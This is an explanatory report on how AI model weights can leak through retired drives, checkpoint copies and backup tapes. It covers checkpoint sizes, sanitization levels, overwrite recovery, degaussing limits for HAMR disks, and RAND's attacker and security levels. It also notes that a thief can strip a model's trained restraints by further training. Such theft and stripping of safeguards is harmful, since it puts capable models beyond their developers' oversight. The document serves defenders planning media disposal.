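# Retired storage media and data remanence as a leak path for AI model weights

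## What data remanence is and why it matters for model weights

Data remanence is data that physically stays on a storage medium, such as a hard disk, solid-state drive, magnetic tape or memory chip, after someone has tried to delete or erase it. Any organization that keeps confidential records faces this problem when its old equipment leaves the building. AI developers face it too, because the weights produced by an expensive training run are files stored on the same kinds of hardware.

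### Why a copied file is enough

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a design for combining them, called the architecture, which takes up far less space. Anyone with both and suitable hardware can run the model. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against a huge body of data to improve the model's outputs. During training, developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state at a given moment. A checkpoint usually contains the weights and the working values of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

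The research organization RAND (2024) focused its report on protecting weights from theft because weights combine nearly everything expensive about a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Both models are now old, but the gap between these costs explains the appeal of theft, since a thief can run the model without paying to train it. The thief would still need to know the model's architecture, which RAND thought they might infer from the structure of the weights.

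If someone steals a password, the owner still runs the service it opens and can change the password, close the account and read the logs. Someone who copies model weights can run the model on other machines, which the owner can't switch off. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, pointed out that a developer can monitor only the use that passes through its own service, and that a thief can remove the restraints trained into a model by training it a little further. Nobody can recall the copies. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

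Weights on a retired drive may still be worth stealing even if the model is old. When Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation appears, he thought it depended on the purpose. A model's age matters in a contest between countries, though a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. Age matters much less for misuse, since a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. A discarded drive may also hold a recent model, because some drives fail early.

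### What deletion leaves, and what sanitization means

A computer's file system keeps an index of where the parts of each file are stored on the drive. Deleting a file normally removes its index entry and marks the space as free, but the contents remain until the computer writes something else there, which may happen a minute later or never. File systems work this way because changing an index entry takes an instant, while overwriting a file of several terabytes can take hours.

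In its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines sanitization as a process that makes access to data on a medium "infeasible for a given level of effort". This wording is from the July 2025 public draft, which a final version replaced that September.

Chandramouli and Hibbard describe devices, such as a basic phone or an office machine, that offer only a factory reset, which may do no more than delete the pointers to the files. They accept this reset as the lowest of their three grades of sanitization, provided that the device's own interface does not help the user recover the data.

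A remnant can matter even if it holds only part of a model, although how much a fragment is worth is uncertain. In discussing a different attack, in which someone tries to work out the weights from a model's answers, RAND left open whether a portion of them would be useful. The same uncertainty applies to a drive that holds one piece of a model, but the drive may also contain passwords or encryption keys that give access to the rest.

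### Three levels of recovery effort

People tend to omit the phrase "for a given level of effort" from NIST's definition, but "unrecoverable" has no clear meaning without it, because one person may be able to read data from a drive that appears blank to another.

At the lowest level, someone connects the drive to a computer and uses ordinary software to look for data through the normal interface, with no special equipment or training. Chandramouli and Hibbard call this a keyboard attack. At the next level, trained staff in a specialist laboratory can examine the medium itself with instruments, so they are not limited to what the drive returns through its connector. NIST calls these methods "state-of-the-art laboratory techniques", meaning the most advanced currently available.

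The highest level is a state agency. NIST's text does not treat it as a separate level; a footnote names a nation-state as an example of a party that one should assume has laboratory capability. For model weights, there is a good case for separating state agencies from other attackers with laboratory capability. The most capable attackers in RAND's scheme have resources comparable to a thousand specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. A sanitization method that defeats every published laboratory technique may not defeat one that an agency has kept secret. An agency can also keep a drive until better instruments are available. Chandramouli and Hibbard tell organizations to consider how long their data will remain sensitive, and weights that could help someone cause large-scale harm may remain sensitive for a long time.

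So "unrecoverable" always means unrecoverable at a stated level. After a factory reset, a laboratory may still be able to recover data that nobody can reach through the device's own menus. That risk can be reasonable for data of moderate confidentiality. Chandramouli and Hibbard let the owner of such data choose a weaker method, on the understanding that someone with enough time, knowledge and skill may retrieve some of it. The risk is too high for a file that intelligence services would pay millions to obtain.

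### Discarded storage among RAND's attack vectors

RAND used the literature and interviews with some thirty experts to list 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a distinct way to get model weights or get closer to them, and they range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. Discarded storage is covered in a passage on waste disposal under "direct physical access to sensitive systems", not as a separate vector. RAND warns there that a company that discards a drive without first erasing or destroying it hands attackers "an easy and low-risk opportunity".

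A separate vector, "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", overlaps with much of direct physical access. The weakness here is a copy that the security team has forgotten or never knew about. RAND mentions backups, research teams' local copies, checkpoints left over from training, and the copy a researcher made for a day and never removed. Its examples for this vector include companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data, while its two examples of direct physical access involve a mechanic with a USB device and thieves posing as janitors. RAND gives no example under either vector in which the lost data were model weights, so the case for retired storage media as a leak path rests on what has happened to other kinds of data.

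The experts also scored each vector's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5).

| Attacker | Approximate scale of one operation | Direct physical access | Additional copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 1 | 2 |
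| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | 3 | 3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | 3 | 5 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 4 | 5 |

The score of 1 for amateurs seems inconsistent with the description "easy and low-risk". This is probably because the score covers the whole vector, including break-ins and impersonation, and a person who buys a used drive or searches a skip needs neither. The figures are therefore little evidence about disposal alone. Each is also only an approximate center of expert opinion on whether a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic defenses, where success includes any step that brings the attacker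 closer to the weights. The experts disagreed widely about physical attacks but fairly little about the category that includes stray copies.

Strong defenses elsewhere do not make up for poor disposal of storage media. RAND treats distinct vectors as independent routes, and gives the example of stray copies, which expose the weights even where the rest of the system is secure. Frontier models take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice as it crosses a network. That size does not help defenders detect the theft of a drive that leaves in a crate of old equipment, because the data never crosses the network.

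RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to the techniques behind AI models. It lists "removal of devices and storage" as a separate vector, which the 2024 list lacked. This vector covers employees who take equipment out by mistake as well as people who do so on purpose.

### The five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker in the table. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs. SL2 adds most opportunistic professionals, SL3 adds crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 adds most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, many of them intelligence agencies. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level.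 Each level has a list of suggested measures that includes those of the levels below. RAND offers the lists as a guide for security teams, not as a formal standard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the definitions but write WSL1 to WSL5 for weights, to separate them from a parallel scale for techniques.

### The life of a storage device

The risk of a leak starts at purchase, because the choice of device determines which sanitization methods will be available later. Some drives have built-in commands for erasing themselves thoroughly. If a device has no effective built-in method, the owner may have to destroy it. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest asking the vendor for a statement of volatility, a document that helps the buyer identify which components hold sensitive data, but they warn that vendors fill it in differently.

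A storage device accumulates data during use, and it may leave the premises well before the end of its life, for a repair or as part of a system upgrade. Eventually it fails, or the owner retires it. A retired drive that still works can carry out an erase command, but a broken one may keep its contents without responding to any command, in which case destruction may be the only option.

The next step is removal, when someone takes the device out of the machine and it passes from one person to another. The chain of custody is the record of who held it at each step. As an example of a gap in custody that led to criminal charges, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2024 indictment of a civilian contractor for the US Navy over the removal and resale of computer equipment, including hard drives associated with sensitive systems.

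The last stage is reuse, return or destruction. The owner may move the drive to another department, sell it, donate it, return it at the end of a lease or exchange it under warranty. Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish between equipment that stays under the organization's control and equipment that leaves it. Equipment out for repair stays under the organization's control if the contract protects the confidentiality of the data. A drive exchanged under warranty, which will not come back, leaves that control. An ordinary warranty claim is therefore a disposal decision, even if the person filing it thinks they are only replacing a faulty part.

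Every stage depends on knowing which devices hold the sensitive files. NIST's guidance assumes an organization already knows this and leaves how to find out out of scope, but it warns that an organization without this knowledge will probably lose control of some of its media.

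## Where copies of the weights are written

Training and running a single model puts copies of its weights on many drives. Software makes most of these copies automatically, to protect a training run against failures, to let colleagues test the model as it improves, or to start a new server faster.

### What a training checkpoint contains

During training, the weights sit in the memory of the GPUs, the processors that do the calculations. That memory loses its contents without power, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint to a persistent medium. A checkpoint is several times larger than the finished model. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on making checkpoints more efficient, explains why this is so with Adam, the family of optimizers that most developers of large language models use. The training calculations use a 16-bit version of each weight (2 bytes). The software also keeps a 32-bit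 master copy for numerical stability (4 bytes), and Adam keeps two running averages per weight (4 bytes each). The total is 14 bytes per weight, seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

The sizes are easiest to see for an invented model with one trillion parameters, the term developers use when they count a model's weights.

| What the file contains | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
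| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 8 TB |
| Full training checkpoint (the three rows above) | 14 | 14 TB |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits, for running the model | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |

A full checkpoint therefore contains the weights twice, and someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need the other 8 TB. *LLMTailor* describes a layout in which the more precise master copy is stored in the optimizer's file. A disposal rule that covered only the files labeled as weights would miss that copy.

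Published sizes come close to this estimate. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean infrastructure company Lablup, reports checkpoints of about 1.3 TB when training a 102-billion-parameter model, or just under 13 bytes per parameter. The industry group MLCommons uses 15 TB for a one-trillion-parameter model in its storage benchmark. Checkpoints can also be much smaller. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) further trained a 125-billion-parameter model at the data company Snowflake and saved 923 GB checkpoints, about 7 bytes per parameter. They used an optimizer that keeps only one running average for most weights, left part of the model unchanged, and stored no separate 16-bit version in that checkpoint.

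### From the training server to shared storage

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 had 419 failures in 54 days on some 16,000 GPUs. Because the GPUs work in lockstep, one failure can stop the entire run, which then resumes from the last checkpoint. MLCommons estimated from these figures that a cluster of that size should save a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have to save one every 1.5 minutes, and for a trillion-parameter model it would write more than 14,000 TB of checkpoints a day.

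Measured rates are lower, at least for the storage that a whole cluster shares. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) analyzed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs whose operators use systems from his employer, the storage company VAST Data. One run, which trained a model with roughly 800 billion parameters, wrote a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes. Lockwood inferred that developers save more often than this to solid-state drives inside the training servers and copy only some of these checkpoints to shared storage. This makes sense because most failures affect a single GPU or network link and leave the server's drives intact. However, VAST's systems record only what reaches shared storage, so the data don't show the local saves directly.

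Yao and He wrote the full 923 GB checkpoint to the local drives of a single training server because a save took only about 70 seconds. They accepted that they would lose the checkpoint if someone replaced the server. But the checkpoint would still be on the drives when a technician took the server away, and the team would have no further reason to think about it.

The share of a model stored on a training server's drives depends on the system's design. Lockwood notes that most training servers have four to eight solid-state drives, so in a setup like Snowflake's, a handful of drives could hold the whole model. In Lablup's cluster, each of the 60 training servers handled at most about 26 GB, or 2%, of the checkpoint and passed it through a memory buffer straight to shared storage. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mixture of these designs, in which frequent, partial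 checkpoints stay in the memory of the same or a neighboring server and only full ones go to persistent storage. A developer could choose such a design to have fewer drives that might hold weights, although *TierCheck* proposes it for speed.

Shared storage is usually a distributed file system, which makes thousands of drives in many machines appear to users as one. Object storage is also common. It keeps each file as a unit that programs fetch by name over a network, as in Amazon's S3 service. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) described object stores as widely adopted for checkpoints. More recently, about one-sixth of the entries in the MLCommons benchmark used S3 storage, according to *MLPerf Storage v3.0* in the trade publication StorageReview.

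Checkpoints may be stored on solid-state drives or magnetic hard disks. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the engineers who trained the Apertus models on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, sent checkpoints to high-capacity hard disks and reserved solid-state drives for data that programs read in small pieces. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that writes new checkpoints to solid-state drives, because other teams download them soon after, and later moves them to hard disks. The file's path stays the same, so an inventory built from file paths would list the hard disks that hold a checkpoint now and omit the solid-state drives that held it earlier.

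Storage systems also duplicate what they receive. Some keep several complete copies, or replicas, of each piece of a file on different drives. The Hadoop file system, on which ByteDance built its own version, keeps three by default. Others save space by instead storing extra data from which they can rebuild a failed drive's contents. Backups have to outlast the original because they protect against mistaken deletion or the loss of a building. Deleting a checkpoint also deletes its replicas in the file system, but the backup stays on separate drives or tapes until its scheduled removal. Cloud providers may keep further copies as snapshots or during a delay before deletion.

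### How many checkpoints accumulate

Lablup detected 523 checkpoints in 55 days, about one every two and a quarter hours for most of that time. Data on the cluster's shared storage grew from 450 TB to 963 TB, mainly because of checkpoint files. All 523 checkpoints would have taken up nearly 680 TB, so someone must have deleted some data, but the growth still equals the size of almost 400 full checkpoints.

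A training run needs only its latest good checkpoint to recover from a failure. According to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025), developers keep older ones for reasons such as studying how a model develops and returning to a point before training became unstable. Wan and colleagues write that ByteDance had to preserve all checkpoint files so that it could trace a model's history.

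Some teams delete old checkpoints on a schedule. The software described in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) keeps the ten latest full checkpoints and 100 small files that record changes between versions, about 151 GB in total for a 7-billion-parameter model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in training, recommends a setting that keeps only two checkpoints.

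Limits on checkpoint retention save space and reduce the number of files that an intruder on the network could copy. They do much less to protect data on retired drives. If a run saves 500 checkpoints and keeps two, the drives may still contain parts of the 498 it deleted. Someone who decides how to dispose of a drive therefore needs to know what it has stored over its whole life, even if the retention period was short.

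### Copies for testing, research and service

Checkpoints leave the training system while training is still going on. Wan and colleagues counted how often, over six months, ByteDance's teams loaded a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that had saved it. They found 19,844 loads for evaluation, 13,080 for moving a model to another stage of training, and 1,870 for resuming an interrupted run. ByteDance previously ran a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result, which left another complete copy in storage. Wan and colleagues built their system partly to avoid this by rearranging the data as it loads. The counts include image and video models as well as language models, and not every load leaves a file on a drive, but they suggest that most checkpoint loads are for purposes other than recovery from failures.

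Researchers' working copies are the hardest to count. ByteDance let its staff choose where to save copies, and some chose local disks for debugging. RAND's measures for SL2 allow for untracked copies, such as a researcher's copy on a separate server, as long as the developer regularly searches its network for copies that break its rules. RAND's measures restrict the weights to a few centrally managed locations only from SL3 upward.

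Engineers make some working copies by accident. They often run programs in containers, which are isolated environments with their own file systems. *What Broke & Why* warns that a folder inside a container can look like part of the shared network storage when it is on the server's own disk. In the guide's example, a 152 GB download appears to succeed, but the next container can't find the file. The engineer will probably then download it again to the right place, and may never learn that the first copy exists. The guide presents this mistake as a cause of wasted time and of training on the wrong version, but it also leaves a copy of the weights on a server whose owner has no record of it.

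Once the model is in service, copies go to inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. These load the weights into GPU memory when they start, and a copy on a local drive saves them from fetching it over the network. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes services that start models on demand and reports tests on servers that already had the model on a local solid-state drive. It also cites usage records in which 20% to 46% of loads by one such system did not find the model in the server's own cache, most often because the operator was extending a single model to several servers. A popular model spreads to more machines as demand rises. These systems serve openly available models, and developers that keep their weights secret may run theirs differently.

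A local copy is avoidable. In reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and improves from the results, the training servers repeatedly send new weights to a group of inference servers. Yao and He sent about 260 GB directly from GPU to GPU after every step, roughly every 22 minutes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that also transfers weights between GPUs without passing them through the servers' main memory or object storage. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes updates that can go through shared storage when the two groups of servers are in different clusters, although these updates contain only the values that have changed. A system that took a step every 22 minutes and stored each update would write about 65 updates a day.

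### Complete copies and spread copies

The places described so far differ greatly in how much of the model a single drive holds. The table shows what one drive would hold of the same invented trillion-parameter model, assuming the files are unencrypted and the system spreads each one evenly across its drives.

| Where the copy is | Weights on one drive | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One drive in an inference server, 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 100% |
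| One drive in an inference server, 4-bit weights | 0.5 TB | 100% |
| One of four drives that share a 16-bit copy | 500 GB | 25% |
| One of eight drives that share a 16-bit copy | 250 GB | 12.5% |
| One of 1,000 drives in a file system, 16-bit weights | 2 GB | 0.1% |
| The same file system with three replicas | 6 GB | up to 0.3% |

Whoever obtains the drive in the first row has the whole model, while the drive in the fifth row holds a thousandth as much, even though it might be the same product. A developer with limited time for checking disposals should therefore start with inference servers and researchers' machines, even though the storage cluster contains far more data in total.

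Compression makes complete copies more common. A server with eight of the GPUs in Lablup's cluster has about 1.5 TB of GPU memory, which is too little for the 2 TB version of the hypothetical model but ample for the 0.5 TB version. An operator who wants to run the model on one server therefore has a reason to compress it, and the compressed weights fit easily on one ordinary drive.

Larger drives weaken the protection that comes from spreading a file across many drives. StorageReview's *Scaling AI Checkpoints* compared a fast 7.68 TB solid-state drive with a 61.44 TB one, which was chosen to show how many checkpoints would fit on one device. The smaller drive could store three 16-bit copies of the invented model but no full checkpoint. The larger could store 30 such copies or four full checkpoints. A shared file system also needs fewer drives for the same space if they are larger. Storage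 the size of Lablup's, about 2,250 TB, would take about 293 of the smaller drives or 37 of the larger ones. An evenly distributed file would leave about 0.3% of its contents on each of the smaller drives, or 2.7% on each of the larger ones.

Keeping old checkpoints increases the amount of data on each drive. One full checkpoint of the invented model puts 14 GB on each of the 1,000 drives. If the developer keeps 400 checkpoints, about as many as Lablup's storage growth represents, each drive holds 5.6 TB of checkpoint data, or 16.8 TB with three replicas. Each drive then contains parts of hundreds of versions of the model, so the 0.1% figure, which describes a single copy, is no longer a sound basis for deciding how carefully to treat the drive.

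All these shares apply only when drives leave one at a time, as when a failed drive goes back to its maker. But an organization that replaces an old storage cluster may hand all 1,000 drives to the same contractor in the same week, and that shipment contains everything the cluster held. The number of drives that go to one recipient then matters more than the amount on each.

### What a compressed or partial copy is worth

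One of RAND's proposals for SL3 lets researchers run their own programs on a server that holds the weights if the server can send out only a small amount of data, such as less than 1% of the model's size per year. To set such a limit, the developer has to estimate how little of the model an attacker would need to do harm.

RAND advised developers to assume 4 bits per weight, whatever precision they use, because models compressed to that level still perform decently. For the invented model, 0.5 TB should therefore count as a complete copy. RAND also warned that part of a model, such as 25% of the weights, might provide dangerous capabilities, because a common architecture called a mixture of experts divides much of the model into sections, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Since attackers may find other ways to reduce the amount of data they need, RAND suggested that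 developers treat the effective size of the weights as at most a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less.

RAND's tenfold discount is a reasonable starting point for discarded drives, although RAND did not have them in mind. It would set the effective size of the 2 TB model at 200 GB or less. If an inference server split the weights evenly across eight drives, each would hold 250 GB and call for the same treatment as a drive with the whole model. This is deliberately cautious, because the same amount of data from a drive may be less useful than the 25% in RAND's example. That 25% might be a useful selection of experts, whereas a storage system usually divides files by size, regardless of where one expert ends and the next begins.

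RAND considered it unclear whether around 1% of the weights would be useful to anyone or need protection, and cautioned that this assessment could change because the field was still young. The 2 GB on one of 1,000 drives is about 0.1% of the weights, and one of 37 large drives holds 2.7%.

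## What deletion and overwriting leave on hard disks and tape

A hard disk stores data as magnetized regions on spinning platters. The regions form circular tracks, and each track consists of sectors of 512 or 4,096 bytes, the smallest unit that the drive reads or writes. A sector keeps its contents without power until the drive writes something else there, so a retired disk still holds any data that its owner has not overwritten.

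### From deletion to a full overwrite

Deleting a file leaves its contents on the disk. IBM Research's *The broken file shredder* (2008), a set of slides for programmers, explains that on Unix-style file systems the file's metadata, such as its size and time stamps, also remains. On a busy checkpoint server, new checkpoints may soon overwrite the deleted data, but if a technician removes the disk shortly after the last deletion, nothing will overwrite the files deleted last.

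A quick format writes a new, empty index for the whole disk. The disk then looks empty, but nearly all the old contents remain. A full format has written zeros to every sector since Windows Vista, while earlier versions of Windows only checked the sectors for faults. The word "formatted" in a disposal record is therefore poor evidence that anyone erased the data.

Some tools overwrite only the free space on a disk, so that the owner can keep the operating system and other files. They create one file that fills the disk and then delete it. Garfinkel and Malan (2006), in *One Big File Is Not Enough*, tested this technique by examining disks sector by sector afterwards. It overwrote deleted file data on the Windows and Mac file systems they tried, but not on three file systems used with Linux, and in one case it missed as much as 60 MB of a 488 MB device. The names of deleted files often survived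 as well. These file systems are now old, so the amounts may not hold for current ones. But AI training servers generally run Linux, and someone who finds a disk could learn from a surviving file name which model it once held.

A full overwrite writes new data to every address on the disk, replacing everything the computer can reach. One pass over a 30 TB disk takes about 33 hours at 250 MB per second. *Secure Deletion Myths, Issues, and Solutions* points out that such inconvenience is a security problem because people avoid inconvenient procedures.

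### Sectors the drive has retired

Even a full overwrite misses some sectors. When a sector starts to fail, the drive's firmware gives its address to a spare sector, and anything later written to that address goes to the spare. The faulty sector keeps some or all of its data, and an ordinary overwriting program can't reach it.

These sectors hold very little of a large model. Even 10,000 retired sectors of 4,096 bytes, which would be a very large number for one disk, hold only about 41 MB, or 0.002% of the 2 TB of weights in the invented trillion-parameter model. RAND was unsure whether even 1% of a model's weights would be useful to anyone. An encryption key, however, may be only 32 bytes long and can fit in one sector. Some drives have a built-in erase command that also covers retired sectors, if the drive still works.

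### Gutmann's 35 passes

People have argued for decades about whether one overwrite is enough, even for the sectors it reaches. Most of the argument goes back to *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* (1996), by Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland. The paper described how traces of earlier data could survive an overwrite, and proposed ways to make recovery much harder. The traces arise because a write head doesn't return to exactly the same position each time, and because the old magnetization slightly affects the new.

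Gutmann's best-known proposal was a sequence of 35 overwriting passes. Eight wrote random data, and the other 27 wrote patterns designed for particular encodings, the schemes by which drives turn bits into magnetic signals. Many people took this to mean that any disk needed all 35 passes, which would take about seven weeks on the 30 TB disk above.

Gutmann rejected that reading in an epilogue to his paper, which Kleiman (2005) forwarded to a security mailing list in *Peter Gutmann data deletion theaory?*. Gutmann wrote that people were treating the 35 passes as "a kind of voodoo incantation". The sequence covered every encoding from the previous thirty years or so, but any one drive uses only one of them, so nobody ever needed all 35 passes. For modern drives, he considered a few passes of random data the best anyone could do. He also thought it unlikely that anyone could recover more than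 one or two earlier layers of data from a recent drive. A later version of the epilogue, quoted by Neuhaus (2020) in *Ex-CIA Joshua Schulte Describes His Data/Crypto Hiding Prowess*, reduced this to perhaps a single layer.

Another argument in the epilogue is much weaker for model weights. Gutmann wrote that even if 10 KB of sensitive data left traces, an adversary would have almost no chance of finding them among 80 GB of other erased traces. But weights can fill a large part of a disk, so an adversary would hardly have to search for them. The case for overwriting weights therefore depends on how little of the old signal survives.

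Gutmann's evidence was also weaker than its reputation suggested. NBER's *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?*, an essay by the economist Daniel Feenberg, reports his check of the references in Gutmann's paper. Feenberg accepted that overwritten bits might be observable in some circumstances, but he found no cited author who claimed to have read the earlier data in overwritten sectors. He couldn't obtain one master's thesis with a promising title, and he doubted that its author had built a machine that could read such data.

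### The 2008 measurements

In December 2008 Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar presented measurements that they hoped would settle whether data could be recovered from a hard drive after a single overwrite. Wright summarized the work in *Overwriting Hard Drive Data*, a post for the security training organization SANS, and wrote that people still commonly claimed such recovery was possible.

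The team tested 17 models of hard disk, from an old 1 GB drive to models that were current when the project began. Some disks were unused, some were freshly formatted, and some had been overwritten with random data 32 times and then with zeros to simulate long use. The team wrote simple known patterns to each disk, overwrote them, and examined the surface with a magnetic force microscope, which maps magnetization, to try to tell what each bit had been before. Since they knew the original patterns, they could count how often they were right.

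The best result was 92% of bits correctly recovered, on an early 1 GB drive that had held only one set of data before the overwrite. For a used drive of the older type, the figure was 56%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Neither figure is high enough to make recovering a long file likely. If each bit independently has a 0.56 chance of being right, the chance of getting all eight bits of a byte right is 0.56⁸, or about 0.01. The table continues the calculation.

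| Data that must be entirely correct | Unused old drive (0.92 per bit) | Used old drive (0.56 per bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 92% | 56% |
| 1 byte (8 bits) | 51% | 1% |
| One 16-bit weight | 26% | 0.009% |
| 128 bytes (1,024 bits) | about 1 in 10^37 | about 1 in 10^258 |

Requiring every bit to be correct is a little too strict for model weights, since a model still works after compression has slightly changed most of its numbers. But at 56% accuracy, 44% of the bits would be wrong, including those that set the sign and size of each number, and the result would be close to random. Accuracy of 92% is more worrying, because about a quarter of the weights would be exactly right. However, the invented model would fill 2,000 of those 1 GB drives, and a disk that stores checkpoints has usually held many sets of data.

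### What the old tests show about current disks

The tests are good evidence that one overwrite defeated this kind of microscope on the used disks of the time, but they don't rule out every other method. Gutmann objected in a further epilogue that the team had confused microscopy with a separate technique in his paper, which works on the signal from the drive. Geer (2009), in *Secure deletion*, directed readers of a cryptography mailing list to that epilogue.

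Disks have become far denser since 2008, and most reasons to expect a change in recovery suggest that it is now harder. A smaller magnetized region leaves less room for a trace of earlier data. Forensics Wiki's *Recovering overwritten data* adds that manufacturers adjust each modern drive to fit in more data, so drives vary a great deal and a method developed on one may fail on another. Gutmann has also said that his early methods don't apply to modern drives. Dušátko (2026), in *Magnetic media destruction question*, quotes a message about shredded disks in which Gutmann contrasts the drives he studied more than thirty years ago with today's "exotic recording technologies". He was unsure whether anyone could get a signal from a fragment without rebuilding the platter.

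This argument is inferred from how disks work, and nobody has published a repeat of the 2008 tests on the newest kinds of disk. The old belief also persists. Dušátko himself recommends three passes for most purposes and seven for sensitive data, and says that traces at the edges of tracks could still be readable, but he gives no supporting measurement. For a developer disposing of disks, sectors that the overwrite missed are a better-established danger than traces left under overwritten data. This applies only to magnetic media, because a solid-state drive normally writes new data to a different place and leaves the old data in place.

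### Degaussing and stronger magnetic materials

A degausser erases a magnetic medium without using the drive's electronics, so it works on disks that have failed and also reaches retired sectors. Fujifilm's *Degaussing Data Storage Tape Magnetic Media* (2020) describes the alternating-current type, which applies an alternating magnetic field strong enough to saturate the medium, then slowly reduces it, leaving the magnetization random.

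On a hard disk, the degausser's field also erases the servo data, the factory-written signals that the drive uses to find its tracks. The disk therefore can't be used again, and the owner can't check the erasure by reading it. The owner has to rely on the degausser being strong enough for the disk.

How strong a degausser must be depends on the medium's coercivity, which is the field needed to reverse its magnetization, usually measured in oersteds. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tests degaussers and rates them in this unit, and an older NSA list warns that complete erasure is not assured if the medium's rating is higher than the degausser's. A degausser bought for one generation of disks can therefore be too weak for the next, and the operator would see no difference in the procedure.

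Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) has made this gap much wider. Fitting more data on a platter requires smaller magnetized regions, but in ordinary materials very small regions lose their magnetization too easily. HAMR disks therefore use an iron-platinum alloy with a much higher coercivity. The write head's field is too weak to change the alloy's magnetization at room temperature, so a laser briefly heats a tiny spot, and the head magnetizes it as it cools, after which the spot holds its magnetization.

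Wang, Ju and Gage (2019) warned in *Method and apparatus for degaussing heat-assisted magnetic recording media*, a patent assigned to the disk maker Seagate, that data might still be recoverable from a HAMR disk after conventional degaussing. They wrote that conventional disks had a coercivity of about 5,000 oersteds and that NSA-approved degaussers were certified for disks up to about 6,000. HAMR disks could range from 10,000 to 100,000, with 40,000 to 60,000 as a typical example. Stronger machines still fall short of that typical range. SEM's *Learn About Degaussers and Bundles* advertises an NSA-listed model with a field of 2 tesla, equivalent to 20,000 oersteds, which is half the low end of the range.

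The patent proposes a superconducting magnet or heat. A magnetic material loses its magnetization above its Curie temperature, and Wang and colleagues put the temperature needed to erase a HAMR disk by heat alone at roughly 300 to 500°C. This explains why the NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), which covers equipment that has held data up to top secret, currently lists incineration above 670°C as the only approved method for HAMR disks. It also refers readers to the agency's equipment lists for additional methods. For conventional disks, the manual allows disintegration, incineration, or degaussing if the owner then bends or breaks the platters. It does not list overwriting as a method.

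The owner first has to identify the type of disk. NSA warns that any hard disk made after 2020 may use HAMR, and tells staff to check the label for a laser safety statement. Data-center disks made after 2012 may also be hybrids, which contain flash memory as well as platters. A degausser doesn't erase flash, so the manual requires staff to remove the circuit board and treat it as a solid-state device. AI developers are likely to encounter HAMR early, because manufacturers sell it in the high-capacity disks that suit large stores of old checkpoints.

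### Tape

Organizations use magnetic tape for backups and archives because it is cheap for data that people rarely read, and because a cartridge on a shelf is out of reach of a network intruder or an engineer who types the wrong command. In 2011 Google restored Gmail messages from tape after a software fault damaged the copies on its disks.

The most common format for such backups is Linear Tape-Open (LTO). An LTO-9 cartridge, introduced in 2021, holds 18 TB before compression, enough for a full 14 TB checkpoint of the invented model or nine copies of its 16-bit weights. A storage cluster might spread the same checkpoint over 1,000 disks, each of little value alone, but a backup could put all of it on one cartridge that fits in a coat pocket.

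Deleting files from tape is also harder. A tape drive writes from one end to the other and can't replace a single file in the middle, so backup software normally removes the file from its catalog and leaves the data until the whole tape expires. Even reusing the tape may not erase the file. If the new backup is shorter than the old one, the old data past the end of the new backup stays on the tape.

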